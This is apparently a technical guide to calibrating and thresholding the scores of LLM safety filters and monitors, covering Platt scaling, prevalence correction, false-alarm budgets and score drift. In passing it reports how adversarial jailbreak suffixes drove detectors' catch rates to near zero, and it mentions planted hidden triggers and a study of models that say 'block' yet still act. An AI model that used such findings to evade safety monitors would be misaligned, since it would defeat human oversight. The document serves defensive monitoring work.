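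References can also vary by topic. Suppose harmless cooking questions average −4.0 and harmless computer security questions average −1.0. A cooking message at −1.5 ranks below a security message at −0.5, but the cooking message is 2.5 above its topic's average and the security message is only 0.5 above. Subtracting the topic averages therefore reverses their order. This could raise the AUROC if the judge reacts too strongly to vocabulary, but would lower it if security messages really are harmful more often, because the subtraction also removes that information. A team should compare the AUROC with and without topic references on labelled messages before adopting them.

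## Fitting the score to labelled cases

The methods below use labelled cases, which are messages that reviewers have marked unsafe or harmless under the policy the filter will enforce, to fit a function that turns a score into a probability. Labelled cases are needed to correct scores that are too close together or too far apart, and to find how often a message with a score of 2 is unsafe, because subtracting a reference score can't do either. The methods need only the stored scores and the labels, and they work without changing the model.

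### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every score by one positive number T:

p = σ(s / T), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Fitting selects the T that minimises negative log-likelihood on the labelled items. A T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found temperature scaling surprisingly effective for image and document classifiers, whose main fault was overconfidence. A base model may need a T below 1, since the base models Cruz and colleagues tested overstated the uncertainty of their census answers.

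Temperature scaling can't correct a shifted score, because a score of zero gives a probability of 0.5 whatever T is. Suppose a prompt biases scores towards "safe", so that half of the messages scoring −1.39 are unsafe. Their raw probability of being unsafe is 0.20, but it should be 0.50. A T of 2 raises it to 0.33 and a T of 10 raises it to 0.47, but a T of 10 also moves nearly every other message close to 0.5. Base models often have this kind of bias, so temperature scaling alone is a poor choice for them. It was also generally ineffective in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), which concerns edits to programs.

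### Platt scaling

Platt scaling adds an offset:

p = σ(a × s + b).

The slope a does the work of 1 / T, and the offset b moves all the scores together. The fit is an ordinary logistic regression with the verdict score as its only input. With a slope of 0.5 and an offset of −1, it changes four scores as follows:

| Raw score | Raw probability | a × s + b | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.73 |
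| 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.27 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −2 | 0.12 |

A positive slope leaves the AUROC unchanged. A negative slope means harmless items tended to score higher than unsafe ones. In that case, the prompt needs attention before the calibration.

Platt's formula is exactly right if the scores within each class follow a normal distribution and both classes have the same spread. Suppose unsafe messages average 0.4, harmless ones average −2.0, the standard deviation is 1.2 in both classes, and the classes are equally common. The slope is then the distance between the averages divided by the variance, 2.4 / 1.44 = 1.67, and the offset is 1.33, so a score of −0.8, midway between the averages, gets a probability of 0.5. Real unsafe messages may be more spread out than harmless ones, because some are blatant and others subtle. In that case the true curve differs from Platt's,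 most of all at extreme scores.

In a small sample, every unsafe item may happen to score above every harmless one, in which case the best slope is infinite and the fitted probabilities are all 0 or 1. Platt's remedy is to replace the label 1 with (n₁ + 1) / (n₁ + 2) and the label 0 with 1 / (n₀ + 2), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unsafe and harmless items. With 20 unsafe items, the target for each of them is 21/22, or about 0.955. *Probability Calibration Trees* traces these targets to Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels.

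A slope borrowed from other work is no substitute for a fitted one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied a slope of √3 from earlier research to a language model's forecasts, and the Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

### When labels replace the label-free corrections

*Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that contextual calibration and averaging over unlabelled items both amount to this kind of fit, with the slope fixed at 1 and the offset estimated without labels. The researchers compared the methods on GPT-2 XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, using film reviews, questions, news articles and encyclopedia entries. With 600 labelled items, fitting both slope and offset consistently did best, especially on negative log-likelihood.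 In most cases, the uncorrected probabilities scored about the same as or worse than always giving each class's overall frequency as its probability.

Platt scaling makes a label-free correction unnecessary if the correction is the same for every message. If a team first subtracts a constant c from every score s, the fitted formula is a × (s − c) + b′, which equals a × s + (b′ − a × c). Only the fitted offset changes, so the probabilities stay the same.

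The number of labels this takes is modest. With the slope held fixed, the standard error of the offset is roughly

1 / √( Σ p(1 − p) ), with the sum running over the labelled items.

If p(1 − p) averages 0.12, the fitted offset has a standard error of 0.20 with 200 labels and 0.72 with 16. An offset estimated from a blank prompt can be wrong by much more, since for WildGuard it moved every score by ln 199, or 5.3. A few hundred labels, with at least 50 from the rarer class, should therefore make label-free correction unnecessary. With only a couple of dozen labels, it is safer to hold the slope at 1 and fit only the offset.

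### Binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning assumes no particular curve. It sorts the labelled items into score ranges and gives each new item the share of unsafe items in its range. With 100 labels in a bin and a true share of 0.30, the standard error is about 0.05, so ten bins need about 1,000 labels for that precision. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) shows that to reach a calibration error of ε, Platt scaling needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε², provided its curve fits, and binning with B bins needs B times as many.

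Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bins, and requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm is called pool-adjacent-violators:

1. Sort the labelled items by score and give each one its label, 0 or 1, as its probability.
2. Find two neighbouring groups where the lower-scoring one has the higher probability.
3. Merge them and give the merged group its average label.
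4. Repeat until no such pair is left.

For eight items with the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the third item is out of order. Merging it with the fourth gives 0.5, which is still higher than the fifth item's 0, so all three merge at 0.33. The result is 0, 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1, 1, 1. The method fails at the top of the range, where it assigns a probability of 1 to every higher score on the basis of only three unsafe items. The flat steps also create ties, which can lower the AUROC.

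*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared these methods on the combined verdicts of several language-model judges. Platt scaling was the most robust default, and isotonic regression overfitted because the combined scores took few distinct values. The study of code edits had larger training sets, and its ECEs for binning and isotonic regression were within 0.01 to 0.03 of the ECE for Platt scaling. The label counts in this table are rules of thumb, not experimental results.

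| Method | Numbers to fit | Labels to start with | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | a few dozen | can't move a shifted score |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 100 to 300 | wrong when the true curve has another shape |
| Histogram binning | 1 per bin | about 100 per bin | noisy shares and jumps at the edges |
| Isotonic regression | 1 per step | 1,000 or more | certainty from a handful of items |

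Kumar and colleagues also propose a hybrid method that fits a Platt curve, divides the items into bins of equal size and gives each item the average fitted probability in its bin. The method needs far fewer labels than plain binning, and its remaining calibration error can be measured because it outputs only a limited set of values.

### Correcting for prevalence

Calibration sets usually contain far more harmful items than real traffic, because a random sample would yield too few. The fitted probabilities are then right for the set and much too high for the traffic. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item with score s is unsafe are

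odds(unsafe | s) = π / (1 − π) × f₁(s) / f₀(s),

where π is the prevalence, and f₁(s) and f₀(s) say how common the score is among unsafe and harmless items. If only the prevalence changes, from π_cal in the calibration set to π_new in the traffic, the last fraction stays the same and

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_cal / (1 − π_cal)].

Suppose half the calibration set is unsafe, but only 0.1% of traffic is. A calibrated probability of 0.95 has odds of 19. The multiplier is 0.001 / 0.999 = 0.001001, which gives odds of 0.0190, so about 1.9% of the messages in traffic with that score are unsafe.

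The correction subtracts 6.91 from the log-odds of every fitted score, so with Platt scaling it changes only the offset. The offset of −1 in the earlier example becomes −7.91, and a raw score of 2 now maps to a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.50. This equals the prevalence because a raw score of 2 is equally common in both classes, so it is no evidence for either.

The corrected figure is only as accurate as the estimate of prevalence. If a team labels 10,000 random messages and finds ten unsafe ones, the 95% interval for the prevalence runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and a score of 0.95 could be corrected to anything from 0.009 to 0.034. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, sets out the correction for classifiers in general. A version of the procedure also estimates the new prevalence from unlabelled scores. It corrects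 the probabilities using a first guess at the prevalence, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate settles.

This correction assumes that, within each class, scores have the same distribution in the calibration set as in the traffic. The assumption fails if the harmful calibration items come from a benchmark of blatant requests while real users phrase harmful requests carefully. It also fails if the harmless items are all small talk and the traffic includes questions about computer security. If 1% of harmless calibration items score around 2, but 3% of harmless traffic does, the corrected odds of harm at that score are three times what they should be.

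Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, contrast this assumption with one in which the share of unsafe items at each score stays the same. The first suits cases where the label comes before the text, as when somebody intends harm and then writes a message. The second can hold when people read a text and then judge it, as moderators do, though it needs further conditions. When scores rise, the estimated increase in prevalence is larger under the first assumption than under the second, which dampens the change. Estimates under the first can even reach 0 or 100%.

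Whether to apply the correction therefore depends on how the team chose its items. If it added known harmful messages to the set, the correction is necessary. If it labelled every message scoring above 1 and one in a hundred of the rest, the set will also contain too many unsafe items, but the share of unsafe items at any given score is the same as in the queue, so correcting for prevalence would be a mistake. Wu and Resnick recommend this second kind of sampling for rare classes because it puts more labels in the score ranges that seldom occur.

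### Building the calibration set

The labelled items should come from the traffic the filter will see. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested what happens when the items come from elsewhere. Instruction-tuned judges stated the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks ranging from mathematics to summarising. The researchers fitted each calibration method on one task and applied it to another, in 448 combinations, and compared this with fitting on just 16 labelled items from the new task.

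| Method | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | another task, 24 labels | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | another task, 24 labels | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | another task, 24 labels | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | the same task, 16 labels | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | the same task, 16 labels | −0.171 | 9% |
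| Prevalence correction from unlabelled scores | another task, 24 labels | +0.023 | 49% |

For both methods tested with each set of labels, 16 relevant labels worked better than 24 from elsewhere. Temperature scaling did best here, probably because stated probabilities tend to be overconfident and one number is easier to estimate than two, so this result isn't a reason to use it for a base model that leans towards one verdict. The prevalence correction worked when Afrin and Shihab artificially changed only the class frequencies, but moving between real tasks changes much more. Even in principle, unlabelled data alone can't settle what share of messages is unsafe. If the same unlabelled messages are compatible with 25% and with 75% being unsafe, any single estimate must be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

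The model version and the whole prompt, including the policy text, solved examples and verdict words, have to stay the same from the first labelled item to the last filtered one. The solved examples should not appear in the calibration set, because the prompt already contains their labels.

A team also needs separate items for fitting the calibration curve and for checking it, because the curve looks more accurate on the items it was fitted to than on new ones. Kumar and colleagues used a third set to choose the bins. Near-duplicates, such as 40 copies of one jailbreak with small changes, belong in the same set. If they are spread across sets, the team is partly checking the curve on the data used to fit it.

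Bootstrapping estimates how uncertain the fitted probabilities are. The program draws a new set of the same size from the labelled items, with replacement, fits the curve again, and records the probability at each score of interest. After 1,000 repetitions, the range covering the middle 95% of the probabilities at each score is its 95% confidence interval. If many items come from one user or one attack template, the program should draw whole groups instead of single items. Afrin and Shihab did this with judges and tasks, because results that share a judge aren't independent.

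A low overall calibration error can hide large errors on particular types of case. Suppose insults and questions about drugs both receive a probability of 0.30, but 10% of the insults and 50% of the drug questions are unsafe. With equal numbers of each, 30% are unsafe overall, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly warns that the same reward model score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative one. Fitting a separate curve for each type takes many labels, so a reasonable compromise is to fit one shared slope with an offset for each type.

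The high-score range also needs its own check. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 messages correctly receive 0.001 and the other 100 receive 0.90, but only 40 of those 100 are unsafe. The ECE is only 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, even though the scores are far too high for the messages the filter is most likely to flag. The maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues describe for high-risk uses, is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.50. Bins with equal numbers of items would also partly hide the error, because a top bin of 1,000 would mix the 100 high scores with 900 low ones and show a gap of only 0.05. It is better to draw the bins by hand around the scores where the team expects to act, and to label enough items in each. If a bin has only ten items and eight are unsafe, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.49 to 0.94.

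Finer bins can reveal calibration errors in other settings too. Kumar and colleagues tested an image classifier after Platt scaling and measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins.

### Training on more of the output distribution

Platt scaling uses one number per message, but in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) fitted a logistic regression to the logits of every token in the vocabulary, at the first position of a chatbot's reply. Their method, MULI, relies on the fact that a safety-trained model gives refusal words such as "Sorry" and "Cannot" more probability after a toxic prompt, even when it goes on to answer. A penalty on the size of the regression's weights keeps most of them near zero.

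The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on ToxicChat. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against the true-positive rate, out of 100. The Llama Guard row uses Llama Guard's verdict score.

| Classifier | Labelled prompts | AUPRC | Toxic prompts caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 10 | 76.9 | 13.8% |
| MULI | 100 | 83.2 | 32.9% |
| MULI | 1,000 | 86.1 | 27.9% |
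| MULI | 5,082 | 91.3 | 42.5% |
| Llama Guard | none | 70.1 | 5.3% |

The last column is noisy because 0.1% of the 4,721 harmless test prompts is about five prompts. This noise may explain the dip at 1,000 labels. The classifier's performance also depends on its training data, and after training on a different collection of chats it reached an AUPRC of only 79.6 on ToxicChat.

In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) trained classifiers on the model's internal activations instead. With Llama 3.2 3B on WildGuardMix, a large safety benchmark, their best classifier reached an F1 of 88.6, compared with 83.8 for MULI, but it has 35 million trainable parameters and MULI has 130,000. Versions that simply averaged the activations or took their maximum did slightly worse than MULI. Neither study measured calibration.

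In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train a guard model to estimate calibrated probabilities directly. The model estimates risk while a chatbot is still writing, with risk defined as the probability that the reply will turn out unsafe, given the prompt and the state of the reply so far. To get training targets, they stopped a model after a few tokens, sampled 16 continuations, and had a judge model label each one. If 4 of the 16 are labelled unsafe, the target is 0.25. ProbGuard takes as input the 50 most likely tokens at each step and their probabilities. The default version is a fine-tuned Qwen3 8B.

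The tests compared ProbGuard with 13 other methods, including guard models, monitors that read a reply as it appears, and classifiers on internal activations, using three instruction-tuned chatbots and three sets of prompts. After ten tokens, ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of chatbot and prompt set, averaging 0.029 against 0.142 for the best alternative, Qwen3Guard-stream. Its average ECE was 0.037 against 0.131. ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE than ProbGuard in one combination, 0.094 against 0.099.

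The comparison favours ProbGuard, because most of the other methods judge the text they are given and were not trained to predict what comes next. Huang and colleagues don't mention refitting those methods' scores to the new target, and Platt scaling might have closed part of the gap. The same judge model supplied the targets for both training and testing, so the test would not reveal any systematic error in its labels.

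The token probabilities seem to contribute less than the training targets. When the researchers gave ProbGuard only the tokens the chatbot had written, its Brier score on Qwen3 8B worsened from 0.0141 to 0.0159, but its ECE improved from 0.025 to 0.018. The drop in performance was larger on Llama 3. Fractional targets are also easy to apply to verdict scores. If three of five reviewers call a message unsafe, Platt scaling can use 0.6 as the message's label, which keeps information that a majority vote would throw away.

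MULI's approach is less certain to work with a base model. Hu and colleagues expect poor results from models without safety training, and GPT-2, the one base model they tested, reached an AUPRC of 63.5. But they used token predictions at the start of a reply, where a base model is unlikely to refuse. We found no test of a similar classifier at the verdict position of a moderation log, where "dangerous" and "illegal" take probability from "unsafe". Fitting weights for a dozen such words would need far fewer labels than using the whole vocabulary, and could show how much each synonym should count.

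## Setting the threshold and controlling false alarms

Even with a fitted curve, a filter needs a threshold. A team can choose it based on how serious each kind of mistake is, or on the share of harmless messages it is willing to flag. The first method requires calibrated probabilities, but the second works with raw verdict scores as long as the harmless messages used to set the threshold resemble the traffic being filtered.

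### Thresholds from costs

Let C_fp be the cost of flagging a harmless message and C_fn the cost of missing an unsafe one. For a message with a calibrated probability p of being unsafe, flagging costs (1 − p) × C_fp on average and passing costs p × C_fn. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

Suppose a false alarm costs $2 in reviewers' time and annoyed users, and a missed threat costs $198. The threshold depends only on the ratio of these two costs. Here it is 2 / (2 + 198) = 0.01, or −4.60 in log-odds, so a 1% chance of a threat is enough to flag a message. If a missed insult costs $8, the threshold for insults is 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.20.

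The probabilities also have to reflect how common harm is in the traffic, so a calibration curve fitted on a set where half the messages are unsafe needs the prevalence correction before the team sets a threshold. If 0.1% of traffic is unsafe and the team skips the correction, a threshold of 0.01 will flag messages whose real chance of being unsafe is about one in 100,000.

Calibration errors far from the threshold don't change the verdict. A message that should score 0.60 but scores 0.90 is above the 0.01 threshold either way. But calibration near 0.01 is hard to check, because only about ten of every 1,000 messages with that score should turn out to be unsafe.

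Few teams can quantify the harm of a missed threat. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes both methods for monitors of AI agents but uses a budget, because its experiments did not measure the harm from false reviews and blocks. The formula can still show how a chosen threshold weighs the two mistakes. A threshold of 0.5 implies that they are equally bad, and a threshold of 0.9 implies that a false alarm is nine times worse than a miss.

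### OpenAI's early content filter

An early OpenAI filter, content-filter-alpha, worked much like a verdict score. *OpenAI Ruby content filter*, 2022 code by aliyeysides, shows how developers called it. The program put the text above a line ending in "Label:" and read a single token, normally 0, 1 or 2, with 2 meaning unsafe.

The program accepted a 2 if its log-probability was above −0.355 (a probability of about 0.70). Otherwise it used 0 or 1, whichever was more likely, or kept the 2 if neither appeared in the returned list. It also counted any token other than the three labels as a 2, so an unreadable verdict never passed as safe.

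If those probabilities were calibrated, a threshold of 0.70 would be the right choice only if a false alarm were 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.3 times as bad as a miss. That would be an odd weighting for a safety filter, so OpenAI probably chose 0.70 because of the false-alarm rate it produced.

*Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output*, a forum thread started by Osho, describes a false alarm caused by the filter's threshold. A list of animal names got the label 2 with a log-probability of −0.35437, just above the threshold. The first reply had the comparison backwards and said this score was good enough to pass, and later replies corrected this. Log-probabilities are negative, so a number closer to zero means a higher probability. Testing a finished filter on one plainly harmful and one plainly harmless message would catch a reversed comparison.

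### Thresholds from a false-alarm budget

For a false-alarm budget of α, the threshold is the score that a share α of harmless messages exceed. With a budget of 0.1% and 10,000 harmless messages, ten messages score above the threshold. The raw scores don't need to be probabilities. The team can set the threshold without any harmful messages, but it needs some to find out what the filter catches.

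The best source of harmless messages is a random sample of the queue. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 3,000 will usually contain no harmful messages, and reviewers can find any that do appear by reading the highest-scoring messages. If 1% of the queue is harmful, the sample will contain about 30, and leaving them in would push the threshold much too high.

A small sample can make a filter look better than it is. If the true false-positive rate is α, the chance of seeing no false alarms in m independent harmless messages is (1 − α)^m. Setting this to 5% gives the number of messages needed for 95% confidence:

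m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

If a threshold produces no false alarms on 2,995 harmless messages, we can say with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is below 0.1%. The same test takes 299 messages for a rate of 1% and 59 for a rate of 5%.

With just under 3,000 messages, the only threshold that meets the 0.1% budget is the highest score in the sample, so a single odd message can set it. Gao uses a more general version of the rule, which sets how many scores may lie above the threshold. With 10,000 harmless messages, a threshold at the fifth-highest score meets the budget with 95% confidence. Simply leaving 0.1% of the scores, or ten, above the threshold would exceed the budget about half the time. When a sample is too small to support any threshold, Gao's procedure raises no alarms and reports the filter as undecided. This happened in a test of web-browsing agents that had only 23 independent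 harmless cases. Reporting zero false alarms as a success there would have been misleading, because the filter raised no alarms at all.

A looser bound can make the same data look useless. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound that adds √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) to the nominal rate, where δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 3,000 messages and 95% confidence, this adds 2.5 percentage points, far more than a 0.1% budget. Controlling false positives also does not limit the share of unsafe items missed, according to the same paper.

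These bounds apply only to messages of the same kind as the calibration messages. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested text-similarity guardrails for AI agents. Its thresholds raised no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models, which would bound the false-alarm rate at about 1.5%. After the request templates and source formats changed, the same thresholds flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

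The false-alarm budget is also an average, and some groups of users may have a much higher rate. In Gao's test on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers plant instructions for an agent, one monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks involving Slack. Those figures come from only two false alarms, but security researchers or nurses could easily have a similarly high rate in a moderation queue. XSTest's prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless, are useful for checking this separately, and some filters flag many of them.

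### Rare harm and precision

If 100 of a million messages are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of them at a false-positive rate of 1% raises 90 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. The table shows how precision would change if the filter still caught 90% at stricter thresholds.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
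|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Reviewers' capacity often determines the acceptable false-positive rate. If a system receives a million messages a day and reviewers can read 500 flagged ones, the rate has to be below 0.05%.

Long runs of false alarms may also make reviewers more likely to miss harmful messages. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent that asked for permission before running commands. Only 13.6% of the testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and trained moderators may do better, but the result suggests that a reviewer who reads a hundred harmless messages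 for each harmful one will miss some harmful ones.

A stricter threshold usually catches much less than 90%. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured this for jailbreak detectors that read the internal signals of four chat models. On Llama 3, a detector called MTK had an average AUROC of 0.962 over twelve kinds of attack. It caught 74% of attacks with a false-alarm budget of 5%, but only 17% with a budget of 1%. The best detector that used internal signals caught 42% at 1%.

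In some ranges, a small change in the threshold can also greatly change the share of attacks caught. On Llama 2, MTK ranked one kind of attack well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but it caught 11% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Before settling on a threshold, a team should therefore plot the share caught against the false-positive rate around it, separately for each kind of harm.

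These detectors don't read verdict tokens, so the exact figures don't apply to a base model. But the same problem will arise with any score whose harmful and harmless ranges overlap at the top.

### Repeated checks

A monitor that checks a conversation after every message, or an agent before every action, has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the checks are independent, the share of harmless sessions with at least one false alarm after 200 checks is

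1 − 0.999^200 = 0.18.

So a filter that is wrong once in a thousand checks would interrupt 18% of harmless sessions.

Checks in the same session are rarely independent, because each one reads much of the same text as the last. Gao gives limits that don't assume independence. The false-alarm rate per session is at least the rate for one check, here 0.1%, and at most that rate times the number of checks, here 20%. It equals the lower limit if the same few sessions trigger every false alarm.

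The team can measure the false alarm rate per session directly instead of estimating it from single checks. They record the highest verdict score in each harmless session and set the threshold from those maximum scores. A target of 1% of sessions requires 299 harmless sessions. Meeting the same target with single checks would require a false alarm rate of about 0.005% per check, and confirming that rate would take about 60,000 independent harmless checks. The sessions should be as long as those in live use, since longer sessions tend to have higher maximum scores.

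Some systems tolerate false alarms by limiting the disruption each one causes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. At that rate, 55% of harmless sessions with 200 independent checks would include at least one false block. After a block, the agent receives the reason and tries another way to do the task. The system escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that is a customer, included a block, though that figure also counts correct blocks.

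### How a shift changes the false-alarm rate

A threshold set on one distribution of scores can give a different false-alarm rate on another. Suppose harmless messages have normally distributed scores with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A threshold of 0 is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean and flags 0.4% of these messages. If an edit to the prompt adds 1 to every score, the threshold is only two standard deviations above the new mean and flags 2.3%. On a million harmless messages, false alarms rise from about 3,800 to about 22,800, although the AUROC hasn't changed.

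Downward shifts are more dangerous because nobody complains about them. Suppose unsafe scores have a mean of 1 and the same spread, so the original threshold catches 75% of unsafe messages. If an edit subtracts 1 from every score, the filter catches only 50% of them, yet it seems to have improved because false alarms drop to 0.04%.

A wider spread of scores can raise the false-positive rate as much as a higher mean. If the mean stays at −4 and the standard deviation grows from 1.5 to 2, the false-positive rate is again 2.3%. Tracking only the average score would miss this change, so a team should also monitor the upper end of the distribution.

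### What makes scores shift

Changing the prompt or interface can make a threshold useless while leaving the ranking almost intact. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three instruction-tuned models while the models judged whether to allow or block a tool call, then applied the same probes while the models chose an action. In the reported examples, one layer from each model, the AUROC was at least 0.997, but balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) was 0.50 to 0.52, about what guessing would achieve.

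Moving only the threshold, using 24 labelled internal states, raised balanced accuracy to between 0.92 and 1.00. In a stricter test with unfamiliar types of scenario and no telltale words, the best AUROC for each model was between 0.76 and 0.88, so the near-perfect ranking was partly due to an easy test. Twenty-four cases are enough to find the midpoint between two well-separated classes, but too few to set a threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

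A new model version can also change the scores. OpenAI says in its *Moderation* guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. A team that runs its own base model can avoid surprise upgrades by keeping a fixed copy. It may still change the scores by accident through quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Rounding the weights changes the logits slightly, and even when the average change is harmless, changes near the threshold can be larger.

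A filter's false-positive rate can change when the traffic changes. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, to set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate. With those thresholds, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts from ToxicChat, depending on the chat model. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts gave lower rates, so the excess came from the kind of prompt rather than the sample size.

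Setting the thresholds again on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-alarm rates back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But the average share of attacks caught on Llama 2 also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0%, which shows that much of the earlier detection had depended on accepting more false alarms.

Public data can also make the live refusal rate look too high. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set the thresholds of three earlier systems for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. On production traffic, those systems refused only 0.036% to 0.073%. The thresholds were therefore harder to cross than intended and may have let more harm through.

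Differences between two sets of real conversations can be just as large. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set guard-model thresholds to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts, 46% of which were in English. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat, which are 79% English. Language is only one possible cause, since 28% of the LMSYS prompts also contained markers in place of personal details. A base model could have a similar problem if its log contains only English entries and a new message is in Bengali.

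*SpecGuard* (2026), a detector of hidden triggers planted in a model, behaved similarly when the task changed. Its signal still separated triggered from clean inputs, but the normal range of scores shifted. Its remedy is to reset the threshold on representative traffic and keep the same detector.

That remedy fails for adversarial text, which lowers the scores of harmful messages but not harmless ones. Tehabsim and colleagues tested 850 harmful requests with a suffix that attackers add to get past a chatbot's safety training. The suffix cut the share that MTK caught from 93.5% to 11% on Llama 2 and from 96.9% to under 1% on Llama 3. Guard models' calibration can also be much worse on jailbreaks, so a threshold set on ordinary messages can't be relied on for them.

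### Finding the cause in the logs

The filter should log every message's raw verdict score, verdict mass and language, along with the prompt and model versions. Scoring a fixed set of stored messages every day, some harmful and some harmless, makes these records much easier to interpret, because a change in the set's scores means that something in the filter has changed. If only the live scores change, the traffic has changed.

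The table gives the patterns one would expect. They follow from how each cause acts on the scores and are not experimental results.

| Cause | Scores of the stored messages | Live scores | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | most move together, often with the verdict mass | jump when the edit goes live | reset the threshold before release |
| New model version | move by different amounts, and the order may change | jump on the release date | check the AUROC, then reset |
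| Quantisation | small shift and more scatter | small jump at the switch | compare the top scores, then reset |
| New language or user group | no change | move for that group only | collect harmless messages from that group |
| Adversarial text | no change | little change overall, with clusters of similar messages below the threshold | add such messages to the tests and use a second check |

A shift shows up sooner in the average score than in the alarm rate. In the earlier example, 200 harmless messages would produce about one false alarm before the edit and four or five after it, an increase that could be due to chance. The average of 200 scores has a standard error of 0.11, so a shift of 1 is unmistakable. Comparing each stored message's new score with its earlier one is even more sensitive, because differences between messages cancel.

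When harmful messages are very rare, the share of all messages flagged is nearly the same as the false-positive rate. If one message in 10,000 is harmful and the filter flags 0.5% of traffic, almost all of those flags are false. The team can therefore track the false-positive rate without labels, but if the share flagged suddenly rises, it has to read flagged messages to tell whether the cause is an attack.

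A team should reset the threshold before releasing any change to the prompt, the verdict words, the model or its numerical precision. It can rescore the harmless messages that set the old threshold without relabeling them, because they are still harmless. If the traffic changes, the team needs a new sample, because the old messages no longer represent the queue. Even without warning signs, a new sample every few months would catch slow changes that the daily averages hide.

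Resetting the threshold automatically from live scores works badly during an attack, because the flood of harmful messages distorts the new threshold, just as it distorts the running average in batch calibration.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Risk control is a way to choose a threshold from labelled data so that an error rate stays below a limit, with a margin that accounts for the sample size. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to monitors that check a chatbot's output as it appears. A harmless sequence counts as one false alarm if any check flags it, so the guarantee already accounts for repeated checks.

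They offer two versions. In terms of verdict scores, suppose a threshold causes k false alarms in n harmless sequences. For a limit ε, the first version takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 1,000 harmless sequences and a limit of 1%, this allows nine false alarms. The false-positive rate is guaranteed to average at most 1% over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, but the rate from any one set may be higher.

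The second version keeps the rate below the limit for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, for example 5%, so it needs a wider margin. An exact calculation allows four false alarms in the same 1,000 sequences, and the slightly more cautious bound that Schirmer and colleagues use allows three. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 harmless sequences under the first version and about 3,000 under the second.

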